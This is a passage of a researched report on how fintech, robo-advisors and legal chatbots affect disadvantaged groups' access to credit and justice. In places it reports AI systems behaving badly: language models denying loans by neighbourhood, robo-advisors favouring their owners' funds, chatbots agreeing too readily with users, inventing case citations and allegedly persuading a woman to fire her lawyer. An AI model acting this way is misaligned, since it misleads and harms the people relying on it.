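Howell and colleagues found evidence for three channels through which automation helped:

- Software lowers the fixed cost of each loan, which makes small loans worthwhile, and Black-owned firms more often needed small loans.
- Online lenders don't depend on branches, so they can serve areas that banks neglect.
- Automated processing leaves employees fewer decisions, such as whose application to handle first, and so fewer chances to discriminate.

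The first two channels account for much of the difference. Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than other firms to have borrowed from a fintech lender, but only 12 points more likely after Howell and colleagues allowed for loan size, location and other firm traits. This remaining gap was larger in places with more hostility toward Black people, as measured by racist internet searches and tests of bias, which supports the third channel. When some small banks automated during the programme, the share of their loans that went to Black-owned firms, initially 4.4%, rose by 6 points relative to similar banks.

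Howell and colleagues tested whether Black owners simply preferred fintech lenders, perhaps because they distrusted banks. They used about 280,000 applications that Lendio, an online marketplace, had sent to lenders more or less at random. Fintech lenders approved Black-owned and other firms at the same rate. Conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points, or about 12%, less likely to lend to Black-owned firms. Owners who avoided banks because they expected worse treatment would have been right, at least in this programme. However, the software mostly verified documents such as payroll records, and did not have to predict who would repay.

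When algorithms set mortgage prices, the gap between minority and white borrowers was smaller but did not disappear. Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace compared mortgages guaranteed by two government-sponsored companies, so differences in interest rates between similar loans could not reflect credit risk. Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more for a purchase mortgage on average, and 5.3 more from fintech lenders, according to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019). On a $300,000 loan, that is about $237 more a year on average and $159 more from fintech lenders. Face-to-face lenders also rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable white applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no gap.

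Automation removed the bias in who got a loan but only part of the bias in what borrowers paid. Bartlett and colleagues think both traditional and algorithmic lenders may charge more to borrowers who have few lenders to choose from or are unlikely to shop around. An algorithm can do this without prejudice, because charging these borrowers more raises profits. AI advisors could also disadvantage such customers if their owners earn more from some recommendations than others. Some robo-advisors already favour their parent company's funds.

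Using a language model to decide loans can bring the bias back. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four small open models on real mortgage applications, changing the racial makeup of the neighbourhood but not the finances. Three of the models denied applications from minority neighbourhoods significantly more often, by up to 20.6 points. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help and sometimes widened the gap. Vohra and Ravikiran's null result is compatible with this finding, because they tested much more capable models and varied names rather than neighbourhoods.

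One study of lending does involve advice, although the advice goes to the lender. *How Costly Are Cultural Biases?* (D'Acunto, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examines Faircent, an Indian website where individuals lend their own money to strangers. When lenders chose borrowers themselves, Hindus favoured Hindus, Muslims favoured Muslims, and lenders of every caste avoided borrowers from the low-ranking Shudra caste. Faircent then introduced a robo-advisor that proposed borrowers without using religion or caste. Lenders could override it but rarely did, and the religious imbalance disappeared.

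The lenders' prejudice had cost them money. When they chose alone, their returns on loans to favoured groups were up to 7.3 points lower, because they had accepted risky borrowers from those groups. D'Acunto, Jain and colleagues conclude that most lenders were mistaken about who repays, rather than willing to lose money because they disliked certain groups. One of the researchers works for Faircent. Still, the people who gained in this case included borrowers who had never seen the robo-advisor and whose own trust in AI made no difference.

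### Who pays for a wrong answer

A wrong answer does damage only if the user misses the mistake and acts on it:

expected loss = chance of a wrong answer × chance the user misses it × cost of acting on it.

Suppose a chatbot gets one in five credit card questions wrong, and acting on a wrong answer costs $40. A user who notices 70% of the mistakes loses an average of $2.40 per question (0.2 × 0.3 × $40). A user who notices only 10% loses $7.20, three times as much, from the same chatbot. Ortiz found that younger retirement savers are more interested in AI advice, and Hiray and colleagues found that younger people know less about money on average, so the typical user may be closer to the one who notices 10% of the mistakes.

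The cost is also harder to bear for people with thin savings, since a $40 fee may cause their next payment to bounce and bring another fee. In Choukhmane and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.2's answers led people to cut their spending sharply after a job loss even when they had enough savings to avoid it. This mistake likewise does the most harm to people in insecure work.

The advice improved in part when Choukhmane and colleagues replaced people's own requests with a detailed template that described their finances and asked for advice in their best interest. Spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner, but the advice on rebalancing portfolios was no better. A chatbot that asked for the missing facts before answering, as a robo-advisor's questionnaire does, could give the same help to people who would not write such a request themselves.

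## What happens when people take legal problems to AI?

Money problems often turn into legal ones. A tenant who falls behind on the rent may face eviction, and a worker who loses a job may have a claim against the employer. American courts generally appoint lawyers only for people charged with crimes, so everyone else must pay for a lawyer, find free help or go without. Many people now ask a chatbot. As with investment advice, whether this narrows or widens gaps between groups depends on who asks, how good the answers are and what help people would otherwise have had.

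### Trust in the courts and the price of a lawyer

Equal Justice Works' *Unequal and Unjust* (2026) reports a January 2026 online survey of 1,613 Americans, conducted for a nonprofit that campaigns for wider access to legal help. The table shows the percentage of each group who agreed with five statements.

| Statement | All | Black | Hispanic | Income under $30,000 | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
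| I trust the legal system to provide justice for all | 45% | 43% | 43% | 44% | 43% |
| I would receive fair treatment | 50% | 46% | 49% | 43% | 44% |
| The system is fair to people without a lawyer | 32% | 40% | 30% | 29% | 29% |
| Race affects whether courts provide fair justice | 49% | 66% | 46% | 47% | 54% |
| Income affects whether courts provide fair justice | 62% | 68% | 63% | 57% | 67% |

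The overall figure of 49% who think race affects fairness includes Black respondents, who made up 15% of the sample. Among everyone else the figure was about 46%, so the gap between Black respondents and everyone else is about 20 points. On general trust in the system, Black respondents were only two points below the average. That difference could easily be chance, because the margin of error for the roughly 240 Black respondents is around six points. Black Americans are much more likely than others to see racial bias in the courts, but few people in any group trust the legal system to serve everyone.

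Black respondents were also more likely than others to think the legal system is fair to people without a lawyer. Equal Justice Works did not ask why. Someone who thinks this has less reason to fear going to court alone, whether or not they use a chatbot.

Confidence looks higher when people are asked about a particular kind of court. 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong* reports that 62% of 1,000 registered voters polled in November 2025 had at least some confidence in their state courts, but 51% thought AI would hurt those courts by adding mistakes that staff can't always catch.

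Cost keeps more people from lawyers than distrust does. In the Equal Justice Works survey, 38% had little confidence that they could afford a good lawyer, as did 49% of those with incomes under $30,000. The survey also found that 26% wrongly expected the court to give them a lawyer if they faced eviction. Between 6% and 10%, depending on the problem, would avoid a lawyer for fear of drawing attention to themselves. A chatbot might appeal to them, as a trading app does to investors who want to avoid bank staff. Asked whom they would trust if no lawyer were available, 52% chose a paralegal and 22% chose none of the helpers listed, but AI was not on the list.

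### Who asks a chatbot

The best figures on who asks AI about legal problems are British. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in the UK. According to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16%) had used a chatbot for help with it.

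Young people were the most likely to use chatbots. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 26% of 18- to 24-year-olds with a dispute did so, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64, although young people had no more disputes than older people. Chatbot users were also more likely to be men and to have a job.

JUSTICE has not published figures by ethnicity, income or disability, and the sample is too small for useful figures on most ethnic groups. If 4% of respondents were Black, about 57 of them would have had a dispute and about nine would have used a chatbot. Britain's digital court services offer a rough guide. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, notes that Black applicants were the least likely to apply online for probate (the right to deal with a dead person's estate), and that people with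 seriously limiting disabilities were more likely to apply on paper. These patterns may not hold for chatbots, which differ from official forms. In the United States, Black and white adults use chatbots about equally.

Only 6% of people who asked AI relied on it alone. AI users consulted 3.7 sources on average, compared with 1.9 for people who did not use AI. They were less likely to have seen a solicitor (34% against 45%) but somewhat more likely to have gone to the free advice charity Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. They may have turned to AI because they couldn't afford a solicitor, or decided against a solicitor after asking AI. The survey doesn't show which, and the two explanations have opposite implications for what AI adds.

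These figures imply that about 57% of people with a dispute had no advice from a solicitor. Some of them won't have needed any, and others got help elsewhere, so 57% is an upper limit on unmet need for a solicitor. Respondents were paid volunteers on Prolific, who probably use chatbots more than most people. Still, the 233 users are 7% of everyone surveyed, close to the 8% in a late 2024 national survey, cited by Sargeant, who said they had used a chatbot for guidance on matters such as legal disputes or tax.

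Seventy-seven people gave the researchers their conversations with AI. They asked about faulty goods, deposits, evictions and dismissals, and many wanted help with writing rather than law. One person needed a script for a phone call with a bailiff. Another pasted an email from their solicitor and asked for it in "normal person language". Several wanted comfort. This worries JUSTICE, which points to evidence that chatbots designed to be warm are more likely to reinforce false beliefs, and that the people who sound most vulnerable get the least accurate answers.

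### AI's advice against a lawyer's

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared legal advice from ChatGPT with advice from British lawyers. The researchers took 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on ones people had posted online, and collected an answer to each from ChatGPT and from a lawyer who specialised in the subject. British participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9. Some knew who had written the answers and others did not.

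| Group | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source named (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Source hidden, repeat experiment (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who did not know the source preferred ChatGPT's advice, and the repeat experiment found the same preference. Among people who did know, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants who saw the labels rated the lawyers' advice 0.56 points higher than those who did not, but rated ChatGPT's only 0.19 points higher, which suggests that people still give some weight to advice coming from a lawyer. The evidence that labels changed the preference is weak, however, because each group had only 50 people. When another 110 people tried to guess who had written each answer, they were right 59% of the time, a little better than chance.

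The preference must therefore come mostly from the writing. Sargeant notes that ChatGPT's advice was more complex and often sounded more confident. In Kapadia and colleagues' experiment on financial advice, by contrast, people liked a planner's style best, but the facts and the recommendation stayed the same. In the legal experiment, the advice itself could differ, and participants weren't judging whether it was correct.

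In one case, a homeowner wrote that the council had rejected a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT cited two planning laws and suggested complying. A lawyer answering the same question explained that a fence needs no planning permission if it keeps within certain height limits, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

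People also seem to become more trusting as they use a chatbot. Sargeant describes a study in which Margaret Hagan asked 15 American adults to use Google's Bard, an early chatbot, to respond to an imaginary eviction notice. Their average trust rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, and they failed to notice invented cases or referrals to organisations in the wrong place. Seven planned to start their own research from the answer. Four wanted definite answers, which they sometimes used without checking, and two would have sent the chatbot's reply straight to the landlord. The group was small and mostly well off and comfortable with technology, so the study can't show how common each approach is. People with less education or confidence online might check less.

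### How much the answers vary

Early chatbots were poor at English law. Francine Ryan and Liz Hardie tested four with questions from a university law clinic, and Sargeant reports that only 13% of first answers were correct. Many answers were too general to use, and about one in five relied on the law of the wrong country, usually the United States. Models have improved greatly since then, so these error rates are out of date. But the paid version of ChatGPT did much better than the free tools, and a similar gap today would give better legal help to people who can pay for it.

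A later comparison, which Sargeant also reviews, found that models made up more when a question was set in London or Sydney than in Los Angeles, probably because their training data contains more American law. Of the subjects tested, models did worst on housing, where many people can't get a lawyer.

The quality of the answer also depends on the user's question. In a study of 3,847 questions from the public to a Czech legal chatbot, 70% contained no facts about the person's situation. Only 3.4% were factual, specific and clearly organised, as a lawyer's question would be. People who know what information a lawyer would need will therefore get better answers from the same program, just as people who know which numbers matter get better financial advice.

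Chatbots built for a single purpose can reduce these problems, but they need a lot of checking. Staff at People's Law School in British Columbia report that their chatbot, Beagle+, got about 70% of difficult questions right in early tests. After refining its instructions and material, they measured over 99% accuracy on 5,300 lawyer-reviewed conversations. Alaska's court system tested a probate chatbot but could not keep up with the checking, and cut its test from 91 questions to 16. Narrow tools can also disappoint people. When Britain's Ministry of Justice tried out a chatbot on child arrangements in 2020, 1,121 people visited, about 290 started a conversation, and only about 44 continued past the first exchange.

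### A different use: judges and AI

Several experiments have measured what people think of judges and tribunals that use AI. This differs from asking AI for advice, but the experiments provide one of the few direct comparisons between Black, Hispanic and white Americans.

Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, recruited 1,800 people, about 600 from each group. Participants read about a judge who decided on bail or a sentence by expertise alone, with some help from an AI tool, or by relying on the tool completely. They rated the judge's legitimacy at 3.32, 3.24 and 3.14 respectively on a five-point scale, so perceived legitimacy fell slightly as reliance on AI increased.

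Fine and colleagues conclude that Black participants were more open to AI in court, but their legitimacy results don't support this. Black participants gave higher legitimacy ratings (3.30) than white (3.21) and Hispanic (3.19) participants, but those averages include ratings of the judge who used no AI, and the effect of AI on legitimacy did not differ significantly between groups. The fairness results are less clear because differences depended on the combination of race, AI use and type of decision. Black participants' trust in AI was also more closely linked to how much they thought judges trusted it. That could mean a judge's endorsement carries more weight with them, or that people who like AI assume judges do too.

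In Britain, adding AI to a tribunal had a much larger effect on opinion. Sargeant reports an experiment in which 58% of people thought an ordinary appeal process was fair, but only 22% did when AI summarised the documents for the judge. This suggests that many people who would ask a chatbot for help with their own case don't want the judge to use one.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

People who go to court without a lawyer are called self-represented, or pro se, litigants. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted their cases in American federal civil courts, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. Self-represented cases made up about 11% of the total for almost two decades, then rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. Their number reached 41,490 in 2025, up from an average of about 23,210 before 2023. The number of cases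 with lawyers did not fall, so people have not been dropping their lawyers in large numbers.

Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, the people who bring cases. Cases with only a self-represented plaintiff almost doubled, from about 19,700 a year to 39,200, while those with only a self-represented defendant fell from about 4,650 to 3,900. The increase was concentrated in types of case that people had often brought without a lawyer before, such as civil rights and foreclosure, with little increase in patents and other specialised subjects. This pattern is consistent with AI making it easier to write a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, but not to run a long technical case.

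Outcomes changed much less than the number of cases. The table shows how self-represented cases ended, among those that ended within 180 days.

| Outcome | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

The fall in losses may reflect a change in the mix of cases. The defendant was the only party without a lawyer in about 18% of self-represented cases before 2023 and about 9% in 2025. If defendants lose outright more often than plaintiffs do, this change would lower the share of losses even if nobody's chances improved.

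State and local courts handle over 90% of American civil cases, including most evictions and debt claims. Shah and Levy expect the increase to be larger there than in federal courts because the rules are simpler, but they have no figures for it yet.

### Complaints that look AI-written

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and "other statutory" cases. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features that earlier research had linked to AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Cohen-Sasson then flagged complaints above a fixed score and subtracted the share flagged before ChatGPT existed. By this measure, AI had visibly shaped about 14% of recent complaints that people wrote freely rather than on a court form.

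Flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others. But among finished cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, a gap of 7.5 points with a margin of error of about five. Flagged cases also ended earlier. They were won no more often, but so few cases reached a judgment for either side that a difference would be hard to detect.

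The dismissal rate can rise even if AI makes no one's case worse. Suppose that 100 people would sue without AI and judges would dismiss 54 of their cases, leaving 46. AI then lets another 50 people sue, and judges dismiss 31 of those cases. The overall dismissal rate rises from 54% to 57%, but 65 cases survive instead of 46. Cohen-Sasson considers this explanation and two less encouraging ones. A chatbot may supply fluent legal language without the specific facts that federal judges look for, or it may agree too readily with users and persuade them that a weak claim is strong.

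Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of flagged complaints came from people whose names had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of other complaints, so repeat litigants do not seem to be filing most of them. Judging by first names, women filed 20% of flagged complaints and 15% of the rest, but the difference is of borderline statistical significance. Neither study has data on plaintiffs' race. Civil rights cases include many discrimination claims, so some of the new plaintiffs probably sued despite having good reason to doubt the legal system's fairness.

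The best clue to plaintiffs' income is the fee waiver, which lets people who can't afford the $405 filing fee sue without paying it in advance. Flagged complaints were about as likely as others to have one. Across all self-represented plaintiffs, however, the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT appeared. Based on average quarterly filings, cases with a waiver rose 31%, from about 1,760 to 2,310, while cases without one rose 72%, from about 2,400 to 4,120. Poorer people are suing more, but lawsuits by better-off people without lawyers have grown faster. If AI is behind the rise, it has helped both groups get into court and widened the gap between them.

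### Is AI the cause?

Shah and Levy say their study is descriptive. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no unaffected group for a difference-in-differences comparison. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they still give AI too much credit. Filings by people without lawyers began to rise in 2021, after the pandemic dip and before ChatGPT, while household debt and missed payments were growing. Self-representation also rose between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis. In 2025 the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which may have left more people to sue for themselves.

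The retreat of federal enforcement could explain part of the jump in 2025, but not the rise to 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. Hardship is a weaker explanation for who is suing. Georgetown Law points out that people who fall behind on their debts get sued, which would increase the number of self-represented defendants, but that number fell. Hardship could still have contributed, because a person in financial trouble may also sue a lender or an employer. AI probably played a part, given the timing, the types of case and the text of the complaints, but nobody knows how large.

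The evidence from the text has its own problems. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and the share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that detectors tend to do worse on kinds of writing they were not tested on, miss AI text that someone has paraphrased, and wrongly flag non-native English speakers. In Shah and Levy's test, the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the rise. But the sample came mostly from cases with lawyers, who also use AI, so the 18% is weak evidence about self-represented people. The sample also can't rule out a higher error rate for immigrants who write their own complaints. A court that used such a detector to decide whom to suspect could treat them unfairly.

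### What court records leave out

So few self-represented cases end in a judgment for the plaintiff that settlements matter more for measuring what litigants gain. In Shah and Levy's data, the number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. A settlement may bring a plaintiff thousands of dollars or almost nothing, and the records don't include the amount. For someone who pays the $405 fee and has a 23% chance of settling, settlements would have to average about $1,760 to cover the fee alone.

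AI may also change what the other side is willing to pay. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, quotes Kristin White, a lawyer who defends employers, as saying that these cases cost 10% to 15% more to defend than typical employment claims. The litigants file more motions and ask for larger settlements. A bigger legal bill gives an employer more reason to settle, whether the claim is good or bad. White's firm earns money from defending such cases, so it has an interest in employers thinking the problem is serious.

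Many disputes never reach a court. Stanford Law School notes that a well-written letter asking a landlord to make allowances for a tenant's disability can persuade the landlord to comply without a lawsuit. Letters and complaints were among the most common things that people in the JUSTICE survey asked chatbots to write. If AI helps most in disputes that stay out of court, court data will miss most of the benefit. It will also miss people who learned from a chatbot that they had no case and saved the fee, and people who gave up a good claim because the chatbot was wrong. JUSTICE plans follow-up interviews to find out whether people acted on the advice and how their disputes ended. Sargeant found no study of how AI help affects an individual's outcome in a British legal case.

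Some people value being heard even if they lose. Cohen-Sasson cites a long tradition of research on this and argues that having a case dismissed by a judge is different from never being able to bring it. That is fair, but it would be little comfort to a plaintiff who expected to win because of a chatbot's answer.

Opposing parties have AI too. By mid-2025, cases in which both sides had lawyers generated 23% more court filings and orders in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT, compared with 38% more for self-represented cases. Georgetown Law cites evidence that debt collectors use AI to file claims in state courts, where they often win because the defendant doesn't respond. If AI helps a collector sue ten times as many people and helps a few of them respond, low-income households as a group could end up worse off, even if every household that used a chatbot benefited.

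### Invented cases, fines and proposed bans

Chatbots sometimes cite court cases that don't exist. Sargeant counts at least 37 British cases up to April 2026 in which people without lawyers filed documents with such citations. In the United States, a database of rulings on the misuse of AI recorded 52 decisions in February 2026, up from two in February 2025, according to Strom. Lawyers also file fake citations, but they have the training and databases to check them. In one British test, researchers asked six AI tools about an invented case, and only two immediately flagged that it might not be real. Those models were older, and newer ones may do better.

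Judges in the United States have fined at least 24 self-represented litigants since the second half of 2023 for how they used AI, more than half of them in the winter of 2025–26. That is very few compared with the tens of thousands of people who sue without a lawyer each year. The largest penalty, more than $66,000 in the other side's legal fees, went to a man who kept citing invented cases after apologising for them. Damien Charlotin, who runs the database, told Strom that many of those fined have a history of abusive lawsuits. An honest first-time plaintiff is more likely to lose credibility with the judge than to pay a fine, but fines fall hardest on people with little money.

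In March 2026, New York legislators were considering a bill that would ban generative AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue the owners of chatbots that did. The same month, an insurer sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, alleging that ChatGPT had persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled.

A ban would protect people like her, who already had a lawyer. People without a lawyer would lose more from it, and the Equal Justice Works survey suggests that they disproportionately have low incomes. A rule could instead allow chatbots to explain the law but not to recommend what to do. In the study of Czech users, about 65% of questions asked for information and 35% for advice on a course of action, so chatbots could still answer most questions under this rule. But the line is hard to draw when a tenant asks what an eviction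 notice means and then what to do about it, and people most need help with the second question.

Cohen-Sasson argues against banning litigants from using AI, because courts could hardly enforce a ban and it would hurt the people AI helps. Courts could adapt by training staff and sorting cases better. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to lower courts or special procedures, and letting judges use AI more. But the public dislikes judges using AI, and this dislike may be strongest among people who already expect the courts to treat them unfairly.
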